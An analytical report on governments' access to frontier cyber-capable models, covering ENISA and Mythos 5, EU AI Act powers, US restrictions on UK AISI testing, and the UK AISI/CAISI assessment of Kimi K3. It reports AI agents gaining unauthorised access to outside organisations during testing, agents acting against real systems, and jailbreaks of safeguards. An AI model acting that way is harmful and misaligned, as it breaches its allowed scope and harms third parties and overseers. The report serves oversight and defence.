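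Anthropic agreed in principle at the end of May. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. The two sides then spent months negotiating the nature and scope of the access, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. During the negotiations, a US directive forced Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 for about two and a half weeks.

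On 10 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. That was 156 days after the April announcement and 101 days after Bloomberg's report. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) noted that ENISA still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1. According to an insider cited by Techzine, UK AISI did not get version 5.1 either, so Anthropic does not seem to have singled out the EU on that point.

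### The comparison with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as a product on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week. The longer wait for Mythos is not equivalent, because Anthropic has never made that model generally available. The cyber-capable model that OpenAI offered in May would be a fairer comparison. Regnier said only that ENISA had previously received OpenAI's latest models, including Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

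It is also unclear what ENISA can do with Mythos 5. As The Next Web pointed out, neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration the agency is testing, so ENISA may be able to measure only the model's safeguards, not its full ability. Techzine reports that the agreement limits ENISA to defensive use. Searching European software for flaws clearly qualifies. Telling the model to take over a simulated company, as UK AISI does, might also qualify because the purpose is defensive, but a strict reading of the agreement could rule it out.

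ENISA has not published findings on either model, so there is no European result to compare with UK AISI's. There is also no public evidence yet that ENISA's access has led anyone to fix a flaw.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act calls a developer a "provider" and puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the Union. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS saw little realistic doubt that Mythos was such a model, because the Act's introductory text specifically mentions offensive cyber capabilities.

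The duties are in *Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the work;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, its sale or its use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

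None of this obliges a developer to let ENISA, the BSI or any other agency use a model. The power to demand access belongs to the European Commission. In its text of the Act, the rules for using that power cover requests for information (Article 91), evaluations (Article 92), corrective measures (Article 93) and fines (Article 101).

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
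| 91 | Require documents and information | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do it | The developer's information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| 93 | Require compliance or safety measures, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
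| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, which includes failing to give access |

The €15 million figure matters only for developers with a turnover below €500 million, since 3% of anything larger is more.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only where an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A report from UK AISI might persuade officials that a model is dangerous, but the Commission would still have to carry out or commission its own evaluation before it could use this power.

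The Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which it adopted on 20 July. The Commission may demand the model's weights, its source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. It can have as much access as the developer's own employees, or more. It can also make the developer turn off logging so that the developer cannot see the test questions. On paper, these powers go beyond AL3, the deepest access level that researchers had proposed in January. UK AISI has tested far more models than the AI Office, but its access depends on voluntary agreements.

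Finding people to use these powers may be harder. The Commission can appoint evaluators through an open call, or directly from its *AI Scientific Panel* (European Commission), which has 60 independent experts. Before it appoints anyone, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, though such ties do not automatically exclude them. The rule is sensible, but experienced testers usually got their experience through agreements with developers. Miles Brundage is on the panel, for example, and his institute, AVERI, ran its secure-enclave pilot with Google.

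### What changed on 2 August

Developers' duties under the Act had applied since August 2025, but the Commission had to wait another year before it could investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Under the plan for that year, the scientific panel would alert the AI Office to systemic risks, and the office would do what it could with few formal tools (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*).

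Mythos Preview appeared about two-thirds of the way through that gap. For most of ENISA's wait, the Commission could therefore request access but not compel it. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen, replying to a member of the European Parliament, said access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" from August. The detailed rules on evaluations took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

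### Models that are not for sale in Europe

Even with these powers, the Commission might have had trouble demanding access to Mythos Preview. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the Act, told POLITICO that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released the model on the market.

The Act covers developers who place a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever they are established, according to the text that Springlex (2024) reproduces. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. A model that Anthropic offered only to selected American companies would not obviously meet that definition.

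CMS considered a harder case, in which a developer blocks a model in the EU but somebody elsewhere uses it to hack European systems. The Act also applies where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", but CMS thought it unclear whether this covers such an attack. On a broad reading, if a model in Texas writes an attack program that runs on a hospital's server in Poland, its output is used in the Union. On a narrow reading, it is not, because the hospital was attacked with the output but did not use it. The narrow reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the words. The clause also refers to AI systems, while the Commission's powers under Articles 91 to 93 concern general-purpose models.

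The Act regulates models, so the legal position probably changed in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. If Anthropic sells Fable 5 in Europe, it would struggle to argue that Mythos 5 is a separate model that has never reached the European market. The Commission could then demand to test the shared model with its safeguards off. The Commission has not had to argue that the two are the same model, because ENISA got access to Mythos 5 by agreement, but it may need that argument for a later model.

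A developer might also keep a model entirely for its own use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as placed on the market if the developer builds it into its own AI system and sells that system or puts it into service. An exception for purely internal processes applies only if the processes are not essential to a product or service for others, people's rights are unaffected and the model does not pose systemic risk. All three conditions must hold, so the exception would not cover a model like Mythos. It is less clear that the rule applies to a system that only staff in California use.

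The largest gap is that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, according to Article 2(8) in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The European Commission's summary of the law, *Scope and objectives*, likewise says the regulation does not cover these activities.

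The research exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview on real software. CMS still thought the programme probably did not count as real-world testing, and that Anthropic could likely rely on the exemption if it needed to. That is debatable, because Mozilla used the model to fix flaws in Firefox, which looks more like using a product than researching one.

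There is also some tension within the Act. Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks that come from a model's "development", which would be an odd duty if everything before release were exempt. One way to reconcile the duty with the exemption is to read the Act as covering risks from how a developer built a model already on the market, while exempting a successor still in training until its release. That reading would leave the Commission with its weakest powers over the newest models, which are often the most capable.

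Even if the Act applies to a foreign model, the Commission's remedies depend on the developer doing business in Europe. The Commission can fine Anthropic or restrict its sales because the company has customers there. A developer with no European customers could ignore a threat to remove its model from the European market, and a criminal using that model would not be affected.

### Why it took five months

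Anthropic's choices best explain the EU's wait in April and May. UK AISI was already testing the model, so Anthropic was evidently not barred from giving access to foreign government bodies in general. It chose to start with American technology companies. This order was reasonable for a programme to fix software, since ENISA maintains no widely used browser or operating system, but European agencies also wanted to assess the danger for themselves. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, told POLITICO he found it deeply concerning that technology companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle such risks.

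The American government contributed to the delay in June, when its directive kept Mythos 5 offline for about 18 of the 101 days between Bloomberg's report and the Commission's confirmation. It may have prolonged the delay further, because Techzine reports that after the ban ended on 30 June, Mythos 5 was available only to approved American organisations. Anthropic declined to comment, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay in July and August was due to American restrictions and how much to disagreement about the scope of ENISA's access.

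The timing also fits the idea that the Commission needed legal power. In May, Regnier said that once enforcement started in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if it needed it. ENISA's access was confirmed 39 days after the powers took effect. But Anthropic had agreed in principle two months before enforcement started, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement", not a formal demand. The prospect of a demand may well have helped to settle the terms, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

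In April, The Decoder favoured Europe's limited testing capacity as the explanation. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £100 million in public funding, and had tested at least 16 models. The AI Office had struggled to hire because its pay scales were rigid and candidates accepted other jobs during the months that recruitment took. By the time Virkkunen replied to Parliament, it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. The Next Web reported that the team that began enforcement had 36 people.

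A developer that wanted useful results quickly therefore had a good reason to go to London first. But ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, so a shortage of staff cannot explain a five-month wait for Mythos. Capacity probably matters more once an agency has access, because opening an account takes a day, while building a test network like Zero Energy takes months.

The Commission plans to close this gap. In July, Virkkunen promised three things in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan*: a European blueprint for deciding who gets access to advanced models and on what terms, a secure platform for testing AI in cyber security by the end of 2026, and a larger evaluation capacity by 2027. The blueprint could shorten the part of the delay caused by negotiating scope, if developers accept its terms in advance.

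### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers to ask for information. It sent requests about cyber security, safety and copyright to selected developers, whom it did not name, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

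In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agent had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Commission's scientific panel also held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

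*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could follow in December or slip to January. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. By that account, as of 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings or used its Article 92 power to evaluate a model in these cases.

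Opening proceedings would mean the Commission is considering a fine. Before opening them, it can demand access to a model and, in urgent cases, order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before it can impose a fine.

The research exemption is the main legal obstacle, because both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument fits the word "development" in Article 55, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act extends that far. The Commission could also argue that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, since the agents attacked real organisations. However, the companies had intended to run contained tests, and applying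 the phrase to an accident would stretch its meaning. The Commission would have an easier case if any of the models involved were on sale in Europe at the time.

These cases will matter for access, though they are not about ENISA's wait. If the exemption protects the companies, the Commission may be unable to use Article 92 to examine a model until the model is on sale or about to be. If its broader reading prevails, the Commission could ask much earlier to see how developers contain and test models.

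### What European defenders went without

The Dutch cybersecurity agency made the most specific complaint in April. Its spokesman, Job Holzhauer, said the actual impact of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found was "difficult to verify without technical details", as quoted in Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic’s Spooky AI Party*. Access to the model would have only partly solved that problem. Anthropic and its partners were keeping the details private until patches were ready, so an agency with access would still have had to find the same flaws itself.

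Without those details, an agency could not tell a water company which of its products were at risk, or judge whether a flaw justified disconnecting equipment before a patch existed. It also could not search its own government's private code as well as Mythos could, or check whether its monitoring would notice an attack by Mythos, unless it had the model. Both checks matter, as UK AISI's exercise on its own cloud platform showed by exposing a hidden weakness and a gap in basic monitoring.

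European defenders still had useful information and tools during the wait. UK AISI's results were public within about a week of the announcement, and European users also got the patches for shared software. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the May hearing that companies were already patching flaws successfully with less sophisticated models. The British government's code-scanning trials later supported his account. An agency that started scanning its code in April with a model anyone could buy probably lost less from the wait than the political reaction suggested.

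Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, told the same hearing that the discussion was not all about Mythos and that Europe should not forget the basics. Much basic work remained. By a count that LaCasse cites, only 21 of the 27 member states had passed laws to implement NIS2, the EU directive on the cyber security of essential services. Virkkunen's July plan also included a campaign to help the maintainers of important open-source projects fix their most critical flaws. Many of Anthropic's own reports were stuck waiting for maintainers to fix the flaws.

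Slow patching limits what earlier access could have achieved. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports ENISA's finding that 45% of surveyed IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems. Suppose ENISA had received Mythos Preview on 7 April and found a serious flaw that day. If the software's maker took two weeks to write a patch, which is Anthropic's average for serious flaws, one of these slow providers would have installed it on 21 July at the earliest. At their usual lag, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November, so the patch could have been in place about two weeks before the earlier date. If ENISA found the same flaw on 10 September, the provider would not install the patch until at least 24 December, nearly seven weeks after the later date.

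## American limits on foreign access to American models

The American government can stop a foreign body from testing a model even when the developer wants the test. In June 2026 it issued a legal order barring all foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Both restrictions ended within weeks, but they strengthened the argument in Britain that British testers need a legal right of access.

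### The June directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time that Friday, it received an export control directive that suspended access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive covered the company's foreign staff. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the directive came from the Commerce Department.

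Export controls mostly restrict goods and technology that leave the country, but they also cover "deemed exports", in which a foreigner gets access to controlled technology in the United States. Under the directive, a British engineer in an American office of Anthropic was therefore in the same position as a tester in London. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

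Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. A developer usually knows a customer's billing address but not the nationality of each person using the model. Greenberg Traurig notes that requests also reach a model through other companies' software and through automated agents. The shutdown also cut off American Glasswing partners from Mythos 5, although the order did not require that. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so partners could still use older ones.

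The letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, the public version. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, also reported that officials had found ways past the safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and concluded that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before launch, the American government, UK AISI and several private organisations had helped Anthropic test the safeguards for thousands of hours. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

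A peer gave a less reassuring account in a House of Lords debate four days after the directive. The peer said UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards before launch, including some that could have produced instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister confirmed that UK AISI had tested both models and said the government was in touch with Washington. The peer's account and Anthropic's could both be true, because a narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous even if it isn't universal. But if the peer was right, UK AISI had found a serious problem and had no power to delay the release.

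A ban based on nationality was poorly suited to countering a jailbreak, which works just as well for an American criminal. Export controls were probably the government's quickest binding tool, since the executive order on AI testing that President Trump had signed ten days earlier was voluntary.

The ban ended on 30 June, after 18 days. Techzine reported that Mythos 5 then became available again only to approved American organisations, but UK AISI must have regained access by 25 July. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the institute was running Mythos 5 in tests from 25 to 28 July.

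### The White House and the partner lists

Until the summer, Anthropic chose who joined Project Glasswing, and OpenAI chose who joined Daybreak. CNBC reported in July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House was now deciding which organisations could use the two developers' new models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, wrote that both partner lists needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House described participation as voluntary.

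CNBC's sources were anonymous, but their account fits what happened in September. It is also compatible, at least formally, with the White House's description. After June, Anthropic knew that the government could take a new product off the market within hours by sending a letter, so it had a strong reason to comply with requests it could legally refuse.

The formal process comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it works:

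1. National security agencies build a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard.
2. The NSA director decides whether a model meets the standard, which makes it a "covered frontier model".
3. The government asks participating developers for access to a covered model for up to 30 days before anyone else gets it.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

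Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House finished the testing framework by its deadline at the start of August. The White House did not publish the framework. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still secret, that outsiders could not tell which models it covered, and that it might or might not stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. He called it a "de facto" licensing system.

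The NSA, not CAISI, has the final say under this order. Without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell how the two would divide the testing. The choice of agency matters to foreign governments because CAISI has published results and worked openly with UK AISI, while the NSA's benchmark is classified.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both writes the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, check the work. These centres already hold defence contracts and don't depend on AI developers for money. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because none are public. The missing criteria are the more immediate problem for a foreign bank or water company, which can't find out whether it is eligible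 or what it would have to change.

### The hold on British testing

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that comparable American organisations did get it. Anthropic had never before left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing. The company announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the American government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

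On 24 September, Politico reported a wider restriction. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the United States had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Trump had met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations on 22 September.

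A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before the models went to partners. The official said that the developers are American companies and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June account, in which UK AISI and the American government both tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. If the government had a rule of strict American priority then, it applied the rule loosely.

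UK AISI still lacked Mythos 5.1 in late September, more than three weeks after American organisations began using it. American review also does not fully explain this delay, because under the executive order the government's 30 days come before trusted partners get a model. The aim of securing American systems explains it better, since repairs take longer than tests. But that aim sets no end date, because organisations never finish securing their systems.

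On 11 October, *The Telegraph* reported that the administration had lifted the hold. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carried a Reuters summary, reported that developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for the UK. It did not oblige any developer to share a model.

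A month after the reported reversal, OpenAI gave UK AISI four days of access to GPT-6.2 Astra. It is less clear whether the institute has received Mythos 5.1 or its successor, Mythos 5.2.

### The case for American control

The best argument for the American policy is that it lets American defenders prepare for a dangerous capability before others learn about it. A model that can break into well-protected networks threatens every network that nobody has checked against it. The American government has an obvious duty to check the country's own hospitals, power stations and military systems first. Many of the companies that make the world's operating systems, browsers and cloud services are also American. If they get the model early and fix their products, users in other countries receive the patches too.

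A second consideration is leaks. Every organisation that holds a model without safeguards is another place from which somebody could steal or misuse it. Suppose that 100 organisations have access and that each independently has a 0.1% chance of losing control of it. The chance of at least one failure is then

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a government might want a short list. The argument is a weak reason to exclude UK AISI in particular, because a 101st organisation with the same 0.1% risk adds only about 0.09 percentage points to the total risk. To justify singling out one tester, officials would need to think it much riskier than a typical partner.

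UK AISI runs models with the developers' cyber filters off, and in July some of the agents it was testing took action against real people and systems. An American official could reasonably want to know that the institute had fixed its testing arrangements before sending it a stronger model. However, the official who spoke to Politico gave the security of American systems as the reason for the request.

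The third argument is that the models are national assets. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of American frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. On this view, a company should not decide alone which foreign governments can use its best hacking model, just as an arms manufacturer should not decide alone where to sell missiles. This argument is stronger for models like Mythos 5.1 than for models that anyone can buy. However, it supports letting the government decide who gets access, and the government could still favour a close ally.

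*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, separates access for governments, independent evaluators and defenders who look for flaws. These categories help explain why the American and British governments see UK AISI so differently, because the institute is both a foreign government body and an evaluator. An American security official has good reason to focus on its status as a foreign government body, while Britain would like its testers to be judged as evaluators.

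### What the restrictions cost

A second tester is useful because it can find weaknesses the first one misses. If two testers work independently and each finds half of a model's serious weaknesses, together they miss only a quarter. The real gain is smaller because testers use similar methods and sometimes work together, so their findings overlap more. But the American government cannot quickly replace UK AISI's staff and cyber ranges.

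UK AISI also publishes reports that companies can use, whereas a classified NSA benchmark can guide American agencies but not a British company's security manager. If the hold had continued into November, UK AISI could not have tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, and the NCSC's warning on 1 December would have lacked its most striking result. American defenders would have missed that result too, because they can read UK AISI's reports as easily as British defenders can.

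Allies face the same attackers as the United States. They receive patches for shared products, but nobody in Washington will search the code that a British ministry wrote for itself. Open-weight models usually trail the best models by four to seven months, so British defenders lose between a seventh and a quarter of their head start for each month they can't use the best model.

The June directive was the least efficient of the American measures because it also interrupted American defenders. The September request was better targeted and burdened American companies less. Most of the burden fell on Britain, which may be why the request was easier to make. As a middle course, the United States could have reviewed each model first but promised its closest partners access by a fixed date. The 30-day limit in the executive order shows that Washington was willing to limit the length of its own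 review.

### Testing that depends on permission

UK AISI's access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements with developers. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, defended this system in evidence to Parliament on 8 July. He said UK AISI was already receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, though he did not rule out legislation, eWeek reported. Less than two months later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without the institute's involvement.

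That happened without anyone breaking a contract or changing a law. In September, too, the American government needed only a request to two companies, not a binding order. UK AISI's technical skill did not protect it, because although that skill gives developers a reason to want the institute's help, pressure from their own government gives them a stronger reason to hold back.

The European Union's new legal powers did not get ENISA access to Mythos 5.1 in September either. But the Commission had not formally demanded the model, so this is weak evidence about what such powers could achieve.

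### Proposals for a British legal right

Calls for legislation began before the September hold. The peer who raised the Fable 5 safeguards in June wanted UK AISI to be able to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models in Britain. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and step in when harms appeared. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the institute's complaint that UK AISI has excellent technical skills but no connection to anyone who can enforce its findings.

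In June, the Commons science committee concluded from that month's directive that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technologies, according to MLex. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* reports that the committee wanted Britain to build its own infrastructure in key areas. That would reduce Britain's dependence, but it would take years and would not give UK AISI more insight into American models in the meantime.

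The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed parliamentary case on 18 November, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers to access models. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that UK AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about safety. It also acknowledged that most leading developers are American or Chinese and outside Britain's jurisdiction.

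In a letter to the committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was still considering the full range of interventions. On 12 October, the day after the reported American reversal, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary", but did not say when legislation would be necessary.

Burnham set out the government's approach on 30 November in evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called for international agreement on four guardrails: humans should be able to control AI systems, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and AI should serve the public good. Britain will hold the G20 presidency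 in 2027 and wants to turn these guardrails into a "Manchester Compact". Burnham also offered UK AISI's expertise to developers and other countries, and pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

The announcement asks companies to cooperate but gives UK AISI no legal right to a model. In the exchange published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham suggested that independent experts could be "embedded within the AI labs". This would help with some of the problems of short access and missing information, but not with an order like the one in June, which covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Under that order, a British expert working in San Francisco would have lost access at the same time as one in London.

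Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, pressed Burnham on whether developers would accept such checks, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence. Burnham answered that his principles came partly from conversations with the companies, some of which had told him intervention was needed.

On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the British intelligence service MI6, asked developers to let independent researchers test models before release. She explained, "Released models cannot be recalled" (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). She compared such testing to safety checks on aircraft and medicines. She also contrasted UK AISI's £80 million a year with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion, a ratio of at least 25,000 to one.

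The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory testing. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he argued the leading developers are in the United States and China, so a law in Britain alone would do little to constrain them and could cause Britain to lose access to their models. British organisations buy most of their advanced AI from abroad, and they need it to defend themselves.

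Reynolds has a point about leverage, because a developer that dislikes a British rule can leave Britain out of a launch, and the British market is much smaller than the European one. But Britain lost access to Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 without having passed any such law, so keeping testing voluntary did not keep the models available. Some evidence also suggests that developers can tolerate a legal power of this kind. The Commission's powers took effect in August, and OpenAI gave ENISA GPT-6 Astra in September.

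How much a British law would help depends on who is blocking access.

| Who blocks UK AISI | What a British right of access could do |
|---|---|
| The developer | Require access as a condition of selling the model in Britain |
| The American government, by request | Give the developer a legal reason to decline the request |
| The American government, by binding order | Very little, since the developer would have to break American law or leave the British market |

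A British law would therefore have been most useful in September, when Washington had only made a request. Even then, Mythos 5.1 was not on sale in Britain, so Parliament would have had to write the duty to cover models that a developer has not released there, or tie it to the developer's other British sales. In June, when Washington issued an order, a British law would have achieved almost nothing. Only an agreement with the United States could protect UK AISI against another such order, which is the best argument for Burnham's international route. An agreement would take longer than a British bill and would need the consent of the government that imposed the restrictions.

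## Testing a foreign model without permission: Kimi K3 and joint government exercises

Testers don't need a legal right of access or an agreement with the developer if the model is already public. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model's hacking ability together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, mentions no agreement with Moonshot. UK AISI and its American counterpart had also jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, but they needed the developers' consent because neither model had been released.

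A tester who has the weights has even more freedom. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes downloading that Chinese model and running it on CAISI's own cloud servers. Z.ai therefore could not read the test questions, limit the number of attempts or change the model partway through. It also had no say over publication, whereas OpenAI's lawyers had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

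Testers who run a model themselves may set it up badly and then blame the model for a poor result. To avoid this, CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and checked its set-up by reproducing two of the company's published test scores. It also ran a compressed version of the model, because Z.ai seemed to give its own customers that version.

### What Kimi K3 could do

The institutes used The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, and ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each based on a real flaw from 2024 or later in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI awards up to 16 marks per task, from early steps such as crashing the program to the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution,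 which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The score is the percentage of available marks that the model earns.

ExploitBench therefore tests whether a model can turn an already fixed flaw into an attack on people who haven't installed the fix, not whether it can find unknown flaws. That ability matters a great deal to organisations like the IT providers in ENISA's survey that took more than three months to patch critical systems.

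The table combines the institutes' results with the more precise ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (out of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

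Kimi K3's score of 32% came from marks for the earlier stages of its attacks. It failed to get full control in all 41 attempts, but its true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

On The Last Ones, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it network access. UK AISI had reached almost the same conclusion about Mythos Preview in April, after the model succeeded in three of ten attempts. If the two models were equally good, Mythos Preview would still lead by at least this much about 29% of the time, so the completions alone don't show which is better. The average number of steps completed is more informative. K3 averaged 17, fewer than Mythos Preview's 22 but close to Claude Opus 4.6's 16, which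 puts K3 about five months behind on this test.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. How well protected a model looks can depend on whether the test uses openly malicious requests, as GLM-5.2's results show. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve similar work without a stated malicious purpose.

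### How much weight the gap can bear

The institutes called their assessment preliminary. Because of how K3 was hosted, they ran only some of their cyber tests, and CAISI's estimate of K3's overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone. The estimates for other models draw on more tasks and more kinds of hacking, so K3's is less certain.

Scores on the same benchmark can also shift between reports. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, dated 8 July, the model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points. In the K3 assessment two weeks later, it scored 24.4%. The institutes did not explain the change. Three points is small compared with the gap to the leading American models, but it is more than a third of K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

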